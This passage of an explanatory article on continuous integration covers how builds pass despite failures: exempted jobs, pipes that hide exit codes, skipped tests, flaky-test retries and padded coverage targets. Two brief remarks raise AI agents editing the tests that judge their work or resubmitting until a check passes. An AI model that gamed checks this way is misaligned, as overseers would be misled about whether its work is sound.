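  script: pytest

test-next:
  image: python:rc
  script: pytest
  allow_failure: true
```

If the second job fails, GitLab puts an orange warning beside it but still reports the whole run as successful. It also marks the commit as passed, with no warnings, so someone has to open the run to see the failure. If the team has another job that runs only after a failure, perhaps to send a message, this failure won't start it, because GitLab counts the exempt job as successful.

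Teams used Travis CI's version of this setting both sensibly and carelessly. Gallaba and colleagues studied 3.7 million jobs from 1,276 open-source projects and found that 12% of passing builds contained ignored failures. Typically, about a quarter of the jobs in such a build had failed. The most extreme case was rubycas-client, which ran 38 jobs to test different combinations of Ruby versions and dependencies. In one passing build, 33 of those jobs failed. The team was still adding support for those versions, and it removed the exemption after fixing the failures over several later changes.

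Another project, spreadsheet, included the exemption in its first configuration and kept it for five years. Gallaba and colleagues found 23 projects that had an exemption in every build, with a median of 151 builds per project.

### Steps and scripts that hide an error

Inside a job, a team can also exempt a single step. On GitHub, the setting is `continue-on-error`:

```yaml
steps:
  - run: pytest
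    continue-on-error: true
  - run: python package.py
```

If the tests fail and the packaging works, the job passes, according to GitHub's *Workflow syntax*. This hides more than GitLab's exemption does, because the job's result doesn't show the failure. Developers can get the same effect on almost any CI service by writing `pytest || true`. If the tests fail, the shell runs `true`, a program that does nothing and returns zero, the exit code for success.

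Those developers at least chose to ignore the error. A developer who only wants to keep a copy of the test output might write this:

```yaml
- run: pytest | tee results.txt
```

In a build step that runs `pytest | tee test.log`, the pipe (`|`) sends pytest's output to `tee`, which prints it and saves it in a file. By default, the shell takes a pipeline's exit status from its last command. `tee` saved the file successfully, so the step passes even if every test failed.

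Bash's `pipefail` option prevents this, but GitHub's default command for running a step on Linux or macOS leaves it out. GitHub adds the option if the developer writes `shell: bash` under the step. That line looks redundant, since the default shell is already Bash, and somebody tidying the file could easily delete it. On Windows, the older `cmd` shell returns the result of the last program it ran. A script that runs the tests and then copies a log file can therefore pass when the tests failed but the copying worked. GitHub advises checking for errors after each command.

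GitLab has a similar trap in `after_script`, a section for commands that run after a job's main work. If those commands fail or time out, the job still succeeds. This makes sense for deleting temporary files, but a check placed there can never turn the build red.

### Skipped tests

A team can also make a red build green by no longer running the failing test. Vassallo, Proksch and colleagues surveyed 124 developers about bad habits in CI for *Automated Reporting of Anti-Patterns and Decay in Continuous Integration*, and 79.9% agreed that skipping failed tests was a relevant one. The researchers proposed detecting it by looking for a test that failed in one build and is missing from the next, successful one.

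Some developers objected that a team can have good reasons to remove a test, such as having removed the feature it tested. Vassallo and colleagues expected such cases not to trigger their detector, because the test would disappear together with the feature's code. That seems too confident, because a developer may remove a feature, see its test fail and delete the test in the next commit. The detector would then raise a false alarm, although a colleague who looked at both commits could quickly dismiss it.

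Skipping tests ended one of the longest breakages that Gallaba and colleagues found. The project orbeon-forms had 485 broken builds in a row over 423 days, and only about 10% of the commit messages from that time mentioned the build, regressions or tests. Two commits before the build turned green, a developer switched off two groups of tests with the message "For now, don't run integration and database tests". On a chart of build results, switching off the tests looks the same as a repair.

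### Skipped jobs and required checks

GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists three results that satisfy a required check: success, skipped and neutral. A service can report "neutral" when it finishes without a pass or fail verdict.

Treating a skipped check as a success lets a team merge a spelling fix in the documentation without running an hour of tests it may not need. But GitHub's result depends on where the team puts the condition for skipping. If the team sets a whole workflow to run only when certain files change, the required check stays "pending" for other changes and blocks the merge. If the team puts the condition on a job inside the workflow, GitHub skips the job and reports success, so the team can merge the change without testing it.

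A more dangerous case can arise when a job depends on another. Some teams have many test jobs and don't want to list each as a required check, so they add a final job and require only that one:

```yaml
jobs:
  tests:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: pytest
  ready:
    needs: tests
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "Ready to merge"
```

If `tests` fails, GitHub skips `ready`. It counts the skipped job as a success, so the required check may not block the merge.

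GitHub has a good reason to skip the later job. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (Sousa and Correia, 2026) points out that steps which depend on a failed step may run on invalid or missing inputs and give misleading results. The mistake is to treat a missing result as a good one. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to the final job so that it runs whatever happened before. The job must also check whether the tests passed, or it will print "Ready to merge" and succeed even if they failed.

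Other companies have chosen different rules for skipped jobs. CircleCI, another CI service, planned to report them to GitHub as successes, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would not report them at all, so a required check stays unmet until the job runs. CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration* confirms that the change took effect. According to Render's *"Neutral" and "Skipped" GitHub checks no longer block auto-deploys* (2025), the hosting company began counting neutral and skipped results as passes in June 2025 for customers who let it release new versions automatically after their checks pass. Before that, only "success" counted.

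### Checks that never ran

Skipped jobs at least appear as skipped somewhere in GitHub's records, but a test program can also run only some of its checks and report an ordinary pass. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that did this. The gate protected a system that searches stored data for certain conditions, and each check specified a condition and the expected result.

The gate once returned PASS after 48 seconds, although the part that checked for false alarms had run neither of its two checks and another part had run only six of eight. Nobody had initialized one of the databases, so every check that needed it produced an error, and the gate recorded those checks as "unavailable" instead of failed. The exit status did not reflect the missing checks. The only outward sign was the short running time, which most developers would have seen as a good thing.

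pytest's rule that an empty set of tests is an error would not be enough here, because six checks out of eight is not an empty set. The gate would have needed to know how many checks to expect and to fail if fewer ran. That number takes some upkeep, since somebody has to change it whenever the team adds or removes a check, but it also makes a missing check visible.

A build can also be green because nobody started one of its jobs. On GitLab, a job that someone has to start by hand doesn't normally block the pipeline. A team might set up a slow security scan this way and see its pipelines pass for months without the scan ever running.

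### How common are misleading results?

Gallaba and colleagues also estimated the share of builds, green or red, that had a misleading or incorrect outcome. Their summary gives an average of 9%, but their calculation gives 9% to 14%, depending on how they treat builds that stayed red.

The 9% is the share of all builds, not just passing ones, that passed with ignored failures. To reach 14%, the researchers added every broken build that the developers didn't fix straight away, reasoning that a failure people ignore can't be very important. But those builds were still correctly marked red, so the 9% is the relevant figure for false passes. It is also incomplete, because it includes only failures that Travis CI recorded. If a script discarded the exit status, the job looks clean in the data.

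Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019) looked for projects that had a CI service but neglected the practice. Their title, *Continuous Integration Theater*, is a term among programmers for "the illusion of practising continuous integration while not really practising it". They found that about 60% of their 1,270 projects had infrequent commits, and 85% had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days. Soares and colleagues cite both figures.

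Both results depend heavily on the thresholds the researchers chose. They called commits infrequent if a project averaged fewer than 2.36 per weekday, the average for the whole sample. A few very busy projects can raise an average, so it isn't surprising that more than half the projects fell below it. A team that made two commits every day would count as infrequent, although the usual advice is to integrate at least once a day. The researchers also took the four-day limit from the sample, setting it at the length that a quarter of all breakages exceeded. A single breakage that long puts a project among the 85%, however long its history. Felidré and colleagues acknowledge that taking thresholds from the same data they are judging is a weakness, and explain that no accepted standard existed.

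Large projects repaired a broken build in one or two days on average, while projects with under 1,000 lines of code took about 20 days. The researchers suggest that small projects may have only one contributor and few users waiting for a repair.

Felidré and colleagues found usable coverage data for only 51 projects. Coverage averaged 79%, but one Java project had 4%, so a green build would have shown almost nothing about most of its code. All 51 had signed up for a service that tracks coverage, and projects that don't measure it may well have lower coverage. Felidré and colleagues and Gallaba and colleagues both found that teams often leave builds broken, but they drew on the same collection of Travis CI builds, which ends in 2016, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate samples.

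### Code that recognizes the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Two programmers responded with a joke JavaScript package called *volkswagen*. According to its npm page, the package detects when a CI server is running the tests and turns any failures into passes. A developer only has to add `require('volkswagen')` to the main test file. The package also includes an "evergreen" badge, and its makers credit an earlier PHP version.

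The joke works because code can easily detect when it is running on a CI server, which usually sets a variable named `CI` that any program can read. The code and its tests also usually run inside the same program, where one can change the other. The package both recognizes the test and interferes with the measurement. The cars only needed to recognize the test, because they really did pollute less during it and the instruments measured them correctly.

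A team can defend against each part separately. The package leaves failures alone when the `CI` variable is absent, so running the same tests on an ordinary computer without that variable would expose it. A stronger defence is to judge the results with a separate program that the tested code has no permission to change. Few teams bother, since they trust their colleagues not to install a defeat device. That trust is harder to justify for an AI agent that can edit the tests people use to judge its work.

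### When is it reasonable to ignore a failure?

Builds would be less useful if any failure blocked everything. If a project had to pass on an unreleased version of Python, a bug in that version could block every merge until somebody else fixed it, so the team would probably stop testing that version and learn of problems later. Teams may also want advisory checks, such as a new style checker that still flags thousands of old lines. Some teams quarantine unreliable tests for similar reasons.

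Many failures also have nothing to do with the change under test. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) examined why developers dismissed failures as unrelated to their work. In 73 of 371 cases (19%), they blamed something external, such as an unavailable package registry, and in another 64 (17%) they couldn't reproduce the failure. These were the developers' own judgements, and some may have been wrong. But Gallaba and colleagues found something similar in the logs. In their sample of Java projects built with Maven, 41% of broken jobs failed outside Maven itself, most often because Travis CI aborted the job, for instance when it ran out of time.

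People who rely on the result need to be able to see the exception. Both `allow_failure: true` and an accidental pipe can turn a build green despite a failure, but only the first identifies the job that may fail and shows a warning beside it. A reader who sees only GitLab's mark on the commit still misses that warning. A summary such as "passed, 1 allowed failure" would take little more space than "passed". Gallaba and colleagues similarly recommend that build dashboards report hidden failures instead of showing only green or red.

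An exception should also cover as little as possible. GitLab can limit one to particular exit codes. For example, a team could tolerate code 137, which usually means the system killed the program, often for using too much memory. An ordinary test failure would still turn the build red. pytest has an optional strict mode for tests marked as expected failures. If such a test starts to pass, pytest reports a failure, and somebody has to remove the marker. The spreadsheet project's exemption had no such trigger, which may be why it lasted five years.

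Software may stay in use longer than the record of the exception that let it pass. GitHub used to keep checks and statuses for at least 400 days. Under a change announced in *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026), it will delete them as soon as they pass the retention period a project has set for its logs. Someone investigating a fault in an old release may be unable to find out which failures the team chose to ignore.

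## What do flaky tests do to the meaning of a pass?

A team that exempts a job has chosen which failure to ignore. When a test is flaky, meaning it both passes and fails on the same code, developers can't tell whether a failure reflects a real problem. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in the Chromium web browser that prints an oversized graphic to check that the browser doesn't crash. In one build, the test timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 when the server ran it again on the same code. Developers found that the test requested a huge amount of memory, which sometimes crashed the process that handles graphics. The second run let the build pass even though something had crashed during the first.

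### Where flakiness comes from

*How To Manage Flaky Tests in your CI Workflows* (Li, 2025) draws on a decade of maintaining CI systems at Dropbox and Databricks. Many flaky tests depend on timing. A test might start a task, wait two seconds and check the result, then fail when a busy server takes three. Others have race conditions, where parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first. Test order can also matter. If one test leaves a file behind, another may pass only if it runs first. Tests may also rely on outside services that are slow, overloaded or down.

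In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) sorted 559 reports of flaky tests by cause. Developers of the database SAP HANA had fixed these tests between 2023 and 2025. Concurrency caused 23% of the problems and time limits 16%. Another 9% came from not waiting properly for a slow operation, and 8% from tests that interfered with each other. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels differed from the researchers' mainly on reports that fitted several categories.

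In 6% of the reports, the cause was a defect in the database itself. That is probably an underestimate, because the concurrency category doesn't separate race conditions in tests from those in the product. In a discussion on Google's testing blog, an engineer reported a higher figure for one team at Google. When a stable test became flaky and the team could trace this to a particular code change, the cause was a product bug one time in six. Practitioners interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben et al., 2021) had also seen people wrongly blame flaky tests when a feature itself behaved unpredictably.

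### How common it is

Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google in 2016 gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack cloud software, takes this to mean that five out of six such failures were false alarms. Micco's figure doesn't quite support that, because a flaky test can also fail due to a real fault in the code.

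Newer figures come from other companies. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* says flaky tests caused up to 21% of build failures on the main line of the front-end code base for its product Jira. It puts the figure for Jira's back end at about 15%, and estimates that the resulting reruns waste more than 150,000 hours of developers' time a year. SD Times' *Why flaky tests are increasing and what you can do about it* reports that a mobile team's chance of encountering a flaky test rose from 10% in 2022 to 26% in 2025. Those figures are from Bitrise, which sells CI services, and the rise may partly reflect teams running more tests. The companies count different things (test runs, tests, failed builds), so their figures can't be combined into a trend.

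Flaky tests make both passing and failing builds less informative. Developers who see many false alarms start to dismiss red builds, and Micco reports that some later found that the failure was real. He compares them to airline pilots who ignored a cockpit alarm. A green build is also weaker evidence if someone may have rerun it until it passed.

### A small error rate and a thousand tests

Suppose a project has 1,000 tests, and each fails falsely in 0.1% of runs, independently of the others. A build is green only if every test passes, so a sound change gets a green build with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The other 63% of the time, the build goes red even though nothing is wrong.

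Now suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault that the tests always catch. Those 50 builds go red, but so do about 600 of the 950 sound ones. Only one red build in 13 then indicates a real fault, so a developer who assumes a red build is a false alarm will usually be right.

Retries remove nearly all of these false alarms. Suppose a failing test may run up to three times and counts as passed if any run passes. A sound test then fails only if it has three false failures in a row, which has a one-in-a-billion chance. With 1,000 tests, about one sound change in a million goes red. The 50 faulty changes still go red because their tests fail every time.

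Some faults make a test fail only some of the time. If a race condition in the product appears in half of all runs, a single run misses it 50% of the time. With up to three runs, the build goes red only if all three fail, so the fault stays hidden 87.5% of the time. With up to six runs, as in Chromium, it stays hidden 98.4% of the time. Users will also encounter the fault at random, but without automatic retries. Similarly, an AI agent that may resubmit its work until a check passes is more likely to get faulty work accepted.

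A team could instead run every test three times and fail the build if any run fails. That would give it an 87.5% chance of catching the fault that appears in half of runs, but it would also fail the build for 95% of sound changes.

Real flaky tests aren't independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 10,000 test-suite runs from 24 Java projects and found that 75% of their 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If the 1,000 tests formed 100 groups of ten that always failed together, a sound change would go red only 9.5% of the time instead of 63%, but each false alarm would look more convincing because ten tests would fail at once. An immediate retry would also help less, since a network that is down for the first attempt is probably still down for the second. Li suggests waiting to retry until the rest of the tests have finished,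 and possibly using a clean machine.

### What happens when developers rerun a build

Restarting a build on Travis CI erased its first result, so researchers who wanted to count restarts had to save results as they appeared and check later whether a build had a new starting time. Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues did this from October to December 2019 for *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020). They found that developers had restarted 56,522 of about 3.3 million builds, or 1.72%. The true share is somewhat higher, because the researchers couldn't detect builds restarted within seconds.

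Nearly 47% of the restarted builds went from failing to passing. The most common reason for restarting was a failed test, which appeared in the logs of 8,384 builds. When restarted, 4,586 (55%) of these passed, compared with more than 78% of the builds that had failed because of an error installing other software. Developers seem to find false test failures harder to recognize than false installation failures, since a failed download is rarely caused by the code change.

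Developers restarted 4.6% of failed builds but only 0.4% of passing builds, so a false alarm was about 11 times as likely to be rechecked as a false pass. Passing builds still made up 17% of all restarts. About 93% of these restarted passing builds passed again, and Durieux and colleagues couldn't find out why developers had restarted them.

Pull requests with a restarted build took a median of 48 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for other pull requests in projects that used restarts. Some of that difference is probably due to the changes themselves, because a complicated change is more likely to run into a flaky test and also takes longer to review.

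In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) repeated the analysis with about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects, collected in 2023 and 2024. Their headline rerun rate of 3.2% looks like an increase because two thirds of the reruns were builds that GitHub had held until a maintainer approved them, often because the author was new to the project. Without them, the rate is 1.1%.

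In 68% of the remaining reruns, at least one job both failed and succeeded. Flaky tests caused 65% of these inconsistent failures, and network problems caused 16%. Some of the others weren't random. For example, a job could fail because a pull request lacked a required label, then succeed after somebody added the label.

Reruns can't identify every flaky failure. Ge and Zhang reran failed jobs up to ten times, then inspected 50 that had failed every time and found that four were flaky.

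### When a 99% accurate filter discards most of the real failures

Reruns are slow, so researchers have trained programs to recognize flaky tests without running them. Haben and colleagues tried this on 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from 2022. Chromium's server reruns a failing test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the server labels the test flaky and lets the build pass. If all five reruns fail, the build fails, and the researchers counted such failures as real.

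They trained their program on the words in each test's source code, using the first 8,000 builds, then used it to classify the failures in the last 2,000. Of the failures it labeled flaky, 99.2% were flaky. But it also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 real failures (76.2%) as flaky, so a team that relied on it would have dismissed them.

Both figures can be true because there were 217,503 flaky failures, or 94 for every real one. A program that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time without catching any faults.

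Part of the explanation, according to Haben and colleagues, is that flaky tests also find faults. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault, 897 (38%) were flaky in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds, only such tests revealed a fault, so ignoring them would have turned 73% of the red builds green. But just 463 of the 1,768 dismissed failures came from tests with a record of flakiness in the training data. The other 1,305 came from tests that merely resembled flaky ones, so the program would have missed most of the real failures even if flaky tests had never found a fault.

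The 76.2% is a share of failures, although the researchers also describe it as a share of faults. One fault can make many tests fail, and in one build 579 tests failed persistently. Some of the failures counted as real may also have been chance failures of flaky tests. An average build contained 178 flaky tests, and if each failed at random in half of its runs, nearly three would fail six times in a row. Most flaky tests probably failed less often, but any such mistakes would exaggerate how many faults flaky tests find. Even if half of the 897 tests were misjudged in this way, about 24% of the tests that revealed faults would still have a record of flakiness.

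The researchers then trained the program on individual failures instead of whole tests. It dismissed only 20.3% of the real failures, but it sent developers about 19,000 flaky ones to investigate. Adding each test's running time and history cut those false alarms to about 2,800, but the share of real failures it dismissed rose to 42.3%. Haben and colleagues concluded that none of these versions was good enough for Chromium to use.

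### What each response hides

Teams have several ways to stop a flaky test from blocking their work. One is to quarantine it, which means either skipping it or running it without letting its failure turn the build red.

| Response | What the test can still block | What the response hides |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun by hand | A failure that repeats | Intermittent faults and, on Travis CI, the first result |
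| Count three failures in a row as one | A fault that appears in almost every run | Most intermittent faults |
| Quarantine | Nothing | Any fault that only this test catches, until the test returns |
| Skip | Nothing | The same faults, and the test's current results |
| Delete | Nothing | The same faults, and the gap itself |
| Fix | Any failure | Nothing, unless the repair weakens the test |

Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco thought this encouraged developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests. The repeated runs also delayed reports of real failures, so a developer whose change broke a 15-minute test learned of it after 45 minutes.

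Google also had a tool that automatically quarantined the worst tests and filed a bug report for each. Li favours this approach and argues that it loses no protection in practice, because developers already ignore tests that often fail for no reason. That is plausible for a team that has no retries. But in Chromium, flaky tests often signalled a fault by failing all six attempts, and quarantine would have hidden those failures. Retries hide fewer faults than quarantine, provided that the test is reliable enough to pass within three or six attempts when the code is sound.

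Atlassian limits the damage by continuing to run quarantined tests. Its system gives owners a deadline to fix a test and restores the test once it has been healthy for a set period. Atlassian says the system "recovered" more than 22,000 builds in a quarter. That figure counts builds that quarantine kept from failing, but it doesn't show how many of the ignored failures were real.

GitLab's *Flaky tests* tells the company's engineers to fix a flaky test quickly or remove it from the suite. Anyone who looks for a removed test will see that it is missing, but few people will look.

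Fixing the cause of a flaky test takes the most work, but it is the only response that can restore both the test's protection and the meaning of its result. At Uber, an AI system described in *FlakyGuard* (2025) produced fixes for 47.6% of the flaky tests it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of those fixes, so about a quarter of the reproducible tests got an accepted fix.

Fixing a flaky test can also hide a fault in the software. In one SAP HANA report, a test expected results in a fixed order, but the database sometimes returned them in another. The developers changed the test to accept any order. This was the right fix if the database never guaranteed an order, but it would have hidden a bug if it did.

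### Passing only on the second attempt

A test tool can retry a failed test and still fail the build if the retry succeeds. In Python, the add-on described in pytest-rerunfailures' *Command Line Interface Options* does this with one extra setting:

```
pytest --reruns 2 --fail-on-flaky
```

If a test fails and then passes, the run ends with exit code 7 instead of 0. GitHub reports that as an ordinary "failure", but a developer can see from the log that the test was flaky.

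Other tools have similar settings. Playwright, a tool for testing websites, counts flaky tests as successes by default, but its *Command line* documentation lists an option to fail any run that contains one. In nextest, a test runner for Rust, flaky tests also pass unless the team changes a setting. Gradle's *Introducing flaky test mitigation tools* describes a retry plugin that can fail the build when a test is flaky, so that a team can detect such tests "without silencing them".

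In Apache Maven's *Add failOnFlakeCount option*, a Java developer explained the need for a limit on flaky tests. Without retries, developers couldn't tell whether a failed build reflected a real failure. Retries showed them which tests were flaky, but the build then succeeded and "there is no pressure to fix the flakes". Maven now lets a team fail the build when the number of flaky tests exceeds a limit the team has chosen. This is a useful compromise for a project with 30 flaky tests, which could set the limit at 30 and lower it as it repairs them.

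Failing the build on every flaky test brings back the 63% failure rate for correct changes, though each failed build now comes with a label identifying the problem. That may be enough to keep the number of flaky tests low in a project that has few, but the policy would stop most work in a project with hundreds.

### Why silence suits each team

If another team's flaky test blocks a merge, the developer can rerun it with one click. Investigating it might take a day in unfamiliar code and would mostly benefit other people. The test's owners have little reason to hurry either because, as Li points out, they keep the protection the test gives their code while everyone else waits for the reruns. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each team acts sensibly and all end up worse off.

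If 50 developers each rerun the same flaky test and move on, none of them learns that it has failed 50 times, and the next person to see it fail knows no more than they did. Flaky tests also use everyone's time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* cites an industrial study in which they took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, while the computing cost of reruns was negligible by comparison.

Quarantine can change these incentives. Other teams can merge again, and the owners lose the test's protection until they repair it, so they suffer the effects of their own delay. This works less well if the test guards a shared component, because every team that uses the component loses that protection but only the owners can decide when to repair the test.

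Keeping flaky tests out of a suite is slow and expensive. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in a test that fails 1% of the time, a team would have to run it about 300 times. Li estimates that doing this for a whole suite on every pull request would turn a five-minute, $1 run into one that takes 25 hours and costs $300. Tests can also become flaky later. At Dropbox and Databricks, most of the flaky tests had been stable for days, weeks or months beforehand.

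Suppression is therefore sometimes the right choice. Li argues that a flaky failure shouldn't block a merge, because nothing about it suggests that the change under test caused it. In the example with 1,000 tests, retries made nearly every red build worth investigating but missed some intermittent faults. A team working on a web page's layout might gladly accept missing them, but a team whose code occasionally charges a customer twice shouldn't, because a single failure in three runs may be its most important result of the day.

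Whichever rule a team chooses, it can keep the first result. GitHub numbers and stores each attempt at a build, so Ge and Zhang could reconstruct what had happened afterward, whereas Durieux and colleagues had to watch builds live on Travis CI. Google built a tool that looks for changes in how often a test is flaky, then tries to identify the code change responsible. A recorded failure can therefore help somebody find the bug behind it, even if it didn't block a merge.

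## What does a coverage percentage measure, and how is it padded?

Many teams set a coverage target. Coverage counts lines that run during tests, even if no test checks the result, so a developer who falls short can often reach the target without testing anything new.

### Lines and branches

Coverage tools most often count lines or branches:

```
line coverage   = lines the tests ran / lines that can run
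branch coverage = branches the tests took / branches in the program
```

Line coverage leaves out blank lines and comments because they can't run. A branch is one outcome of a decision, so an `if` statement has two, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. If the statement has no `else`, a single test can run all its lines while taking only one branch, so branch coverage is stricter than line coverage.

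Line coverage also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. *Structural Testing*, a teaching page, applies one test to a function that picks the winner of a blackjack game. The test covers 60% of the function when it takes ten lines and 83% when it takes six. In the shorter version, each `if` shares a line with the action that follows it, so the tool counts the line as covered even if the action never happens. Google largely avoids this problem by enforcing style rules that keep most lines to a single statement (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, *Code Coverage at Google*, 2019).

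### One function, three sets of tests

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers orders of 50 or more for free:

```python
def delivery(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A developer could test this function in at least three ways:

```python
# No assertion
def test_runs():
    delivery(80)
    delivery(20)

# Weak assertion
def test_cheaper():
    assert delivery(80) < delivery(20)

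# Exact assertions
def test_prices():
    assert delivery(80) == 0
    assert delivery(50) == 0
    assert delivery(49) == 5
```

Each version runs all three lines inside the function and takes both branches, so each has 100% line and branch coverage. If somebody changes `>=` to `>`, an order of exactly 50 will cost 5 to deliver. Only `test_prices` will fail, because neither of the other versions includes an order of 50.

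Mutation testing repeats this experiment with many small faults. Each altered program is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

| Planted fault | No assertion | Weak assertion | Exact assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | missed | missed | caught |
| `>=` becomes `<` | missed | caught | caught |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | missed | missed | caught |
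| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | missed | missed | caught |
| **Mutation score** | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| **Line and branch coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test without an assertion would fail if the function crashed, but it would pass for almost any prices the function returned.

Coverage and mutation testing are both poor at detecting missing code. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. Its caller handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for success and the fatal error reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it looks redundant because it doesn't raise coverage. A mutation tool changes only existing code, so it can't plant a fault in the missing error handling.

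### The cost of mutation testing

Mutation testing takes much longer than measuring coverage, which requires only one run of the tests. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants for each of five Java programs. If a program's tests took one minute, running them on 50,302 mutants one after another would take about 35 days. Tools can save much of that time by running only the tests that reach the altered line and stopping at the first failure.

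People also have to check the mutants that survive, because some of them aren't faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero by one and stops when the count equals 10. A mutant that stops when the count is 10 or more behaves identically, so no test can kill it. No program can reliably identify all of these equivalent mutants. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, 9,630 mutants survived the full set of tests, so spending one minute on each would take a developer about 160 hours.

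Google reduces this work by not planting faults in code that developers generally don't want to test, according to *Productive Coverage* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2024). Google's safety-critical projects use mutation testing because it is a stricter standard than coverage.

### How to raise the number

Suppose a project has 1,000 lines that can run, its tests run 600 of them, and the team needs 80%. The developers could test another 200 lines properly. They could also reach the target with much less effort by:

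- **Calling code without checking it.** A test like `test_runs` that starts the whole program might run 200 new lines by itself.
- **Testing trivial code.** Functions that only return a stored value are easy to test and rarely contain a bug, but each of their lines counts as much as a line that calculates a price.
- **Excluding lines.** In Python's Coverage.py, the comment `# pragma: no cover` removes a line from the count, or a whole block if it is on the block's opening line. Excluding 250 untested lines changes the figure from 600/1,000 to 600/750, which is 80%.
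- **Counting fewer files.** Leaving a folder with 250 untested lines out of the tool's settings has the same effect, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell.

Exclusions can be legitimate. A team might exclude generated code, or code that runs only on an operating system the CI server doesn't have. An exclusion comment is easy to search for, unlike a missing assertion.

A coverage target can discourage developers from writing safer code. blog.ploeh.dk's *Code coverage is a useless target measure* (2015) describes a function that crashes with an unhelpful error if it receives no customer. Adding a check for this lowers coverage unless the developer also tests the check, and according to the post, developers in a hurry often leave it out. If the tests run 90 of 100 lines, adding a two-line check without a test lowers coverage to 88.2%, so the change would fail a 90% minimum.

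### What happens when managers require a percentage

Brian Marick, a software testing consultant, made the classic argument against coverage targets in *Classic Testing Mistakes* (1997). He describes managers who adopt coverage because it gives them a simple number when it is hard to know how good the testing is before a product ships. He argues that if they judge testers by that number, the testers will reach it as quickly as they can. They will spend less time designing tests to find bugs and avoid testing any line twice.

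Skipping tests that rerun covered lines can miss bugs, because most bugs depend on the conditions under which a line runs. A line that divides two numbers may work for years and then fail when the second number is zero. In the delivery example, `delivery(80)` and `delivery(50)` run the same lines, but only the second catches the change from `>=` to `>`.

Marick thinks coverage is useful after the tests are written, as a clue to what the testers forgot. If no test runs the error check on line 343, they may have neglected user errors in general. They should then think of all the errors a user could make, and may discover that the program lacks several other checks. Marick contrasts this with a quota in a line quoted in Fowler's *Test Coverage*: "I expect a high level of coverage. Sometimes managers require one." A tester with a quota has reason to write one test that triggers line 343 and move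 on. That raises coverage and removes the clue, but leaves the other errors untested.

This argument is convincing, but most of the evidence that targets lead to padding is testimony. Marick was describing what he had seen as a consultant. *Don't Measure Unit Test Code Coverage* also says that measuring coverage encourages programmers to write worthless tests. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender warn on Google's testing blog against copying and pasting tests to meet a coverage number. None of these sources gives a count of such tests. People can also write worthless tests by accident. In *A Manager's Guide to Evaluating Test Suites*, Marick, Bach and Kaner (2000) mention 3,000 automated tests that reported success whatever the product did. The testers had been trying to keep harmless product changes from breaking the tests.

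For *Running a Red Light*, Sterk, Wessel and colleagues (2024) surveyed developers whose projects used Codecov, a service that reports coverage on pull requests. They contacted 2,000 developers and received 278 complete responses. Most respondents said they sometimes wrote tests just to improve coverage. That isn't necessarily padding, because those tests can still be good. About 19% complained that people mistake coverage for quality, and one of them said this encourages "shoddy tests".

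More than 80% of respondents also said they at least sometimes ignored a failing coverage check. Their reasons included more urgent work, a trivial drop in coverage, code that was hard to test, and a failure unrelated to the change. Ignoring a check is better than padding in one way, because the low figure stays visible.

Researchers could test Marick's argument more directly by recording a team's coverage and mutation score before and after it introduces a coverage target. If coverage rose much more than the mutation score, the new tests would probably be running code without checking it.

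### Does higher coverage mean that tests find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes took the tests that developers had written for five open-source Java programs, which ranged from about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random sets of three tests, 1,000 of ten, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 sets. They measured the coverage of each set and the share of mutants it killed.

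Coverage predicted the share of mutants killed very well when the size of the test sets was ignored. Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of sets, was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the five programs. It is 1 if the set with higher coverage always kills more mutants, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if the set with higher coverage always kills fewer.

But a set of 1,000 tests usually has higher coverage and more kills than a set of ten. When the researchers compared only sets of the same size, the relationship was weaker in every program and generally moderate. For Apache POI, tau fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on set size.

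They also calculated a second score, which counted only mutants in code that a set of tests ran, to measure how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach. Among sets of the same size, this score's correlation with coverage was generally low, and for the date library Joda Time it was almost zero. This is a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of thorough tests. The score is less suited to judging coverage as a whole, because it gives no credit for reaching more code, which is coverage's main purpose.

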